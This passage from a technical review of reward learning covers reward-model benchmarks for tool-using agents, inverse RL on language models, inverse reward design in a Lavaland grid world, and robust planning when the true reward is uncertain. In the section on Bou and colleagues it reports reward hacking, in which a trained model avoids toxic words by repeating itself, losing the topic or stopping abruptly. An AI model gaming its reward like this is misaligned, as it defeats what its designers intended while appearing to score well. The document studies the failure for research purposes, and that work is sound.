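Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested reward models on complete runs by agents that call software tools. They built 1,171 pairs of runs in which both agents had the same request and tools but one did better. A panel of language models chose the better run, and two people who independently checked 291 pairs mostly agreed with each other. They tested both ordinary reward models, which score each run separately, and language models that read both runs and choose one.

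| Test | Best ordinary reward model | Best language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all seven groups | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Recovering from errors | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 58.5% | 84.8% |

The ordinary reward models did well at judging recovery from errors, perhaps because the runs contain explicit error messages. On unsafe requests they scored between 49.0% and 58.5%, but this group has only 51 pairs, so all of these scores are within about 1.2 standard errors of chance. GPT-5 was the best judge there, but newer models have since replaced it and may do better.

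Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. But the longest single run has just under 30,000 tokens, so only a few pairs of runs can reach that length, and the evidence for the drop is weak.

Judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly, an error Wang and colleagues call effort bias. Judges also rewarded agents for repeating a failed call unchanged, and weak judges rewarded agents for completing the original plan when a user had changed the request halfway through. In each case, the judges rewarded an action that is often useful but achieved nothing in that run. The lever reward has the same flaw, although Wang and colleagues do not make that comparison.

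These results concern unfamiliar behaviour more than changed dynamics. Both runs in a pair used the same tools, and the researchers did not compare the same reward model before and after a change in how the tools worked, so the experiment does not test the theorems about new transition laws.

Specialised training seems to help reward models judge tool use. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tested models that score the individual steps of tool-using agents. Larger and more capable models did better, but size and general ability were not enough without specialised training. *ToolRM* (2025) found that leading language models and specialised reward models had significant weaknesses on a tool-use benchmark, and trained a family of small reward models specifically for tool use.

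### Recovering the reward of a trained language model

Some researchers apply IRL to language models that are already trained, to find out what reward they were trained on. Earlier, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) used IRL to train language models from demonstrations, and also analysed the resulting rewards.

Joselowitz and colleagues used RLHF to make small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, produce less toxic text. The true reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they could check their results against it. For each prompt, they paired an answer from the trained model with one from the starting model, and learned a reward that scored the trained model's answer higher. The learned rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84% and 89%. Training new models with these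 rewards reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller language model. Eight of these reward models classified text about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 0.80, but they differed considerably from one another in how they scored toxic and non-toxic text. Some penalised toxic text heavily, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task.

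Some of the variety is harmless. Rewards of −10 for toxic text and 0 for other text lead to the same policy as rewards of 0 and 10, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy. The size of the gap between toxic and non-toxic text does affect the policy when λ is fixed, and so do differences in score within each group. F1 doesn't measure the gap or these differences, because it depends only on which side of a threshold each text falls.

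In theory, these pairs contain enough information to recover the reward. Suppose RLHF has reached the best policy, and an observer sees unlimited pairs with one answer from each model. The log odds that the first answer came from the trained model then equal the difference between the two answers' true rewards, divided by λ. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to such pairs therefore recovers the true reward, except for its scale and a constant added for each prompt. The remaining variety in the experiment must come from limited data, training that stopped short of the best policy, and a fitting method that only tries to separate the two groups of answers.

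Bou and colleagues, who used a similar set-up with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They divided the pairs into five rounds, updated the distribution after each, and trained language models on the average reward from each round. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. The model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or stopping abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent and relevant.

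This is good evidence that a reward can fit the observed choices and still fail under optimisation, and that more data of the same kind can sometimes fix the problem. The failure was probably an error outside the data, because the starting model rarely produced broken text and so the first round of pairs contained little information about how to score it.

Bou and colleagues also tested whether the distribution can be used to detect unfamiliar text. The correlation between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data was 0.989. But the model would show much the same pattern even if its weights were wrong. The reward is a weighted sum of the text's features, so uncertainty about the weights produces more uncertainty about the reward when the features are further from their average. The distribution also covers only rewards of this form, so the model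 can become more certain even if the true reward is not among its candidates.

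## Acting on a reward that is only partly known

A system sometimes has to act before anyone knows which of several rewards is the true one. Bou and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, trained language models on the average of the rewards that fitted their data. A system could also plan for the worst case among those rewards, ask a person for more information, or repeat what worked in training. These approaches can lead to different behaviour once the environment changes.

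Writing the reward by hand does not remove the uncertainty. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. She would have wanted the robot to avoid lava, but she never thought of it, so nothing in the reward keeps the robot out when it meets some.

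"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind. If those places had no lava, a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour, so the robot can't tell from the written reward how she feels about lava. Inverse reward design is the task of inferring the true reward from the written one.

### From the written reward to the true one

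The reward for a run is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice writes and w the true weights. The model supposes that Alice can roughly foresee how the robot will behave in the training environment, and that she is more likely to write weights that make it behave well by her true standard:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the robot's average feature counts in the training environment when it follows w̃, so w·φ̃ is the average true reward it earns there. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Suppose she can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot round a lawn and one that sends it across. If the true reward for going round is 1 higher, she writes the first with probability 0.731 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 5.

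The robot then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief about w before it sees the written reward. Z(w) sums the exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Without Z(w), weights that give all behaviour a high reward would always seem most likely.

No run in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava and the other terrains are independent, its belief about lava does not change.

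Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with either a random sample of rewards or a sum over all possible runs. Summing over runs amounts to ordinary IRL with β imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour the written reward produces in training. Under this approximation, a written reward is as ambiguous as demonstrations in a single environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and the robot treats them as evidence about one true reward.

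### A terrain missing from training

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the deployment maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest test, one of the robot's features indicated lava and was always zero in training. In another test, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched on every terrain in training. In deployment, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Rewards based on either sensor produce the same behaviour in training, so a robot that follows the written reward literally may drive into lava if that reward relies on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target.

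In the harder tests, the robot saw each square only as 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated designer's values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and did not account for the possibility of lava. The written reward came either from a regression on 1,000 examples of the three known terrains or from a classifier that assigned every square to one of them.

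The robot inferred the true reward and then planned with its remaining uncertainty about it. It drew a sample of possible weights and chose the run with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. This robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, including in the regression version, where no feature represented lava. The classifier version was much harder for both robots because the classifier often labelled at least one lava square as the target, and the robots then planned with these wrong labels.

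The designers in these experiments were simulated and made the kind of errors the model assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had not yet tested the method with people. The inference also fails if no combination of the robot's features comes close to the true reward, for example if the only features are the red, green and blue values of a square.

### What caution costs

A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things like the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The rule also lets one unlikely reward override all the others. If 1% of the plausible weights make a terrain terrible, a sample of ten weights includes such a case about 10% of the time, and a sample of 500 includes one about 99% of the time. The robot's caution therefore depends partly on the sample size.

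The choice with the best worst case also depends on where each reward sets its zero. Suppose two rewards, X and Y, fit the data, and the robot can take a road or a path. Under X the road is worth 3 and the path 2, and under Y the road is worth 0 and the path 4. The road's worst value is 0 and the path's is 2, so the robot takes the path. Adding 5 to the value of every run under Y doesn't change which route is better under Y, but the worst values become 3 for the road and 2 for the path, so the robot switches to the road.

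Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore needed a reference point and compared three. One gives the starting state a value of zero, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Another compares each run with the other runs available in the same environment. The third, which produced the best results, gives the average behaviour in training a value of zero, so the robot falls back on runs like those it made there. The researchers attribute this result to the similarity between the training and deployment maps, and they expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

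When taking the minimum over the sampled weights, choosing the worst weights separately at every step was much more robust than choosing one set for the whole run. A single set protects against every dangerous terrain only if some sampled weights give low reward to all of them at once.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Inverse reward design assigns probabilities to the possible rewards. Another approach keeps the whole feasible set, meaning every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, and treats none as more likely than another. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) study this set in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. They analyse how limited knowledge of the expert and the environment leads to error in the reconstructed reward, and how that error affects a policy in another environment.

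Even a perfect estimate of the feasible set does not identify which of its rewards is the expert's. Using an arbitrary reward from the set in a target environment requires the transfer assumption that every reward that explains the expert in the source would also explain what the expert would do in the target, so that the source's feasible set lies inside the target's. In the two-lever world, this fails when someone swaps the wires, because the lever reward explains a person who likes room A under the original wiring but not under the new one. Even when the assumption holds, both sets contain a reward of zero everywhere, which gives a planner no guidance.

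The set can also be hard to compute. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) found in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating it could handle large state spaces.

### The smallest worst loss

Without the transfer assumption, a system needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from what the user wants to do. Let x be the thing the user will deploy, such as a policy, and let L(r, x) be the loss from deploying x if r is the true reward. Their rule is

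min over x, max over r in the feasible set, of L(r, x)

For planning in a new environment, L is the policy's suboptimality there, meaning how far its return falls below the best possible return. In the example of the road and the path, the road could lose up to 4 and the path up to 1, so the rule picks the path. Adding a constant to either reward no longer affects the choice, because the best route gains the same amount as the chosen one. The rule still depends on scale, since multiplying one reward by ten multiplies its losses by ten.

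Lazzati and Metelli call the loss that remains under this rule the uninformativeness of the data for that use. The test from Skalse and colleagues, described earlier in the report, shows only whether the data are sufficient for a use, while uninformativeness measures how far they fall short.

The two-lever world illustrates the rule. Suppose the only doubt is how much of L's appeal comes from the lever and how much from room A. Let the reward be 0.9u for pulling L and 1 − u for room A. The room reward has u = 0, the lever reward has u = 1, and every other value of u explains the same behaviour. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, u is between 0 and 1.11.

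After the wires are swapped, L may be worth up to 0.9 less than R or up to 1.1 more. A machine that always pulls L could lose 0.9, and one that always pulls R could lose 1.1. The robust policy pulls L with probability 0.55 and loses at most 0.495, whichever reward is true. If rewards could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the best guarantee would be a loss of at most 1.44, and with no limit on rewards, no policy could guarantee a maximum loss. The guarantee therefore depends on having a good reason for the limit.

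The algorithm in this paper, Rob-ReL, solves the narrower problem of estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another in a given environment. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value between the two policies that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the width of the range. The researchers prove that, with finite data, the error exceeds this bound by at most ε with high probability if the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε². The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback with some margin.

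The experiment used a simulated three-lane road with objects, some of which a person named Alice likes more than others. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true value was 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the possible values ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have produced an error of 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the six pieces of feedback did not establish whether Alice prefers steering right or left. The experiment used exact policies and transition laws, so it did not test the effect of limited data.

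### The average reward

In a later paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that the worst-case rule may be too conservative and is generally hard to compute for planning. They prefer the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible rewards. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Its average value over the feasible rewards therefore equals its value under their average, so the planner needs only one reward, the centroid of the feasible set.

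The feasible set is unbounded, so averaging its rewards requires choosing a bounded part of it. The usual choice gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before any data is observed. They instead bound the state values and advantages that a reward produces, which gives equal weight to every possible expert policy. The centroid of this bounded set then has a simple formula for each model of the expert, up to a positive scale and a constant.

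| Model of the expert | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Strict maximiser | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for any other; 1/k for each of the k actions in states the expert never visits |
| Entropy-regularised | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a\|s) minus the logarithm of the largest probability in that state |

The entry for the entropy-regularised expert follows from Cao and colleagues' formula, in which only the state values are free. The limits on those values are symmetric around zero, so the values average to zero and only the log π(a|s) term remains.

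This centroid is the entangled reward that AIRL learns when the reward's form is unrestricted. The centroid for a strict maximiser contains only information already in the policy. After the swap in the two-lever world, a planner using either centroid keeps pulling L, which loses 0.9 if the person likes room A.

L is better on average, but the individual rewards are almost evenly split. With the smallest limit for which the paper guarantees that the averaged set contains every reward between −1 and 1, L is the better lever after the swap under about 51% of the averaged rewards, and R under the other 49%. Lazzati and Metelli also show that their equal weighting of policies in the source may not hold in the target.

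In the source environment, the method does guarantee that the best policy under the centroid is also best under the true reward. If a strict maximiser visits 100 states, each in at least a tenth of its runs, 76 sufficiently long runs are enough to determine the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. For an entropy-regularised expert with five actions, each with probability at least 0.05, the corresponding bound for an error of 0.1 is about 36 million runs. This worst-case figure is so high because the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate.

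Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on a 10 × 10 grid. In the target environment, the arrow commands worked in reverse, so the command for right moved the agent left. One expert had moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The policy from the centroid closely resembled one designed to match, as nearly as possible, how often the expert had used each command in each square. Both policies tried to repeat the expert's commands. If the expert had wanted to reach the square where it stopped, repeating the command for right would move the agent away from it. The simulations do not establish whether the expert would have wanted its commands repeated.

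### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Sometimes an observer has to predict an agent's actions rather than choose them. Knowing the agent's reward may not be enough, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who sees the agent's choices, their results and the reward, but doesn't know the agent's world model, which is its beliefs about how actions cause outcomes. They assume that the agent takes the action that is best according to its world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the training environment. They call such an agent grounded.

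In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients taking a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high.

The training data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure, so the system may believe anything about them from certain failure to certain success. It may expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. If 80% of patients had had high blood pressure in training, with the same success rates, the ranges would be 80% to 100% and 40% to 60%, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

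Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for a change that sets a variable to a known value z. When the agent gets no other information about the case, the observer can rule out action b exactly when some other action a satisfies

P(success and z | a) > P(success and z | b) + 1 − P(z | b)

The right-hand side is the most optimistic belief about b that the training data allow. If the condition fails for every pair of actions, then for each action there is some world model that fits the data perfectly and would lead to choosing it.

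The table shows how weaker assumptions widen the range of beliefs about how much better treatment 1 is than treatment 0.

| Assumption about the system | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs match the training data | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 for any event | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of observed successes | −0.64 | 0.82 |
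| It pursues a measure with no known relation to success | −1 | 1 |

If the system knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, no matter what the training data are. Information about the new environment can help, but it isn't always enough. In the example, the observer still can't rule out a treatment after learning that 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure. Training in several environments narrows the range of possible beliefs, as it narrows the range of possible rewards.

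The bounds hold only if every action has some chance of appearing in the data in every situation. They also describe what an observer can prove, so an agent may behave predictably even when the bounds rule nothing out.

### Worst case, average, asking or familiar behaviour

The swapped levers allow a direct comparison of the rules. The table uses the limits from the earlier example for the worst case and the centroid for the average. Copying the old actions means pulling lever L as often as before, while copying the old destinations means going to room A as often as before, which now requires lever R.

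| Rule | Probability of L after the swap | Loss if the room reward is true | Loss if the lever reward is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Copy the old actions | 0.711 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Copy the old destinations | 0.289 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Ask until the preference is clear | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows show that using familiar behaviour as the safe choice requires someone to decide first what counts as familiar. The centroid keeps the expert's commands, while the best reference point in Lavaland kept the kinds of terrain that the robot had crossed. The two agree until the effects of actions change. Once they change, choosing between the two is the same problem as choosing between the lever reward and the room reward.

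Averaging over the possible rewards is reasonable if the weights reflect real knowledge. If a new terrain has a 10% chance of being worth −100 and is otherwise worth 0, its average value is −10, so a robot that averages will make a sizeable detour to avoid it. But the weights often reflect ignorance. If the robot thinks the terrain is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, the average is 0, and it drives across as if the ground were ordinary.

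Planning for the worst case makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and a safe alternative exists, as in Lavaland, where the robot can usually drive around the lava. If every available route is unfamiliar, the choice depends mostly on the limits someone set on the possible rewards. Worst-case planning also gives up any benefit that the data cannot confirm.

Only asking reduces the uncertainty, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. The uninformativeness measure suggests asking when even the best choice could lose more than the user can accept. Choosing the environments well, as Villin and colleagues do, makes each answer more useful. But questions take a person's time, and the robot may reach the lava before anyone replies. A system also asks only if its candidate rewards disagree. If they all share the same error, as when a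 reward model for a language system overrates a kind of answer that nobody compared, the system will act confidently without asking.
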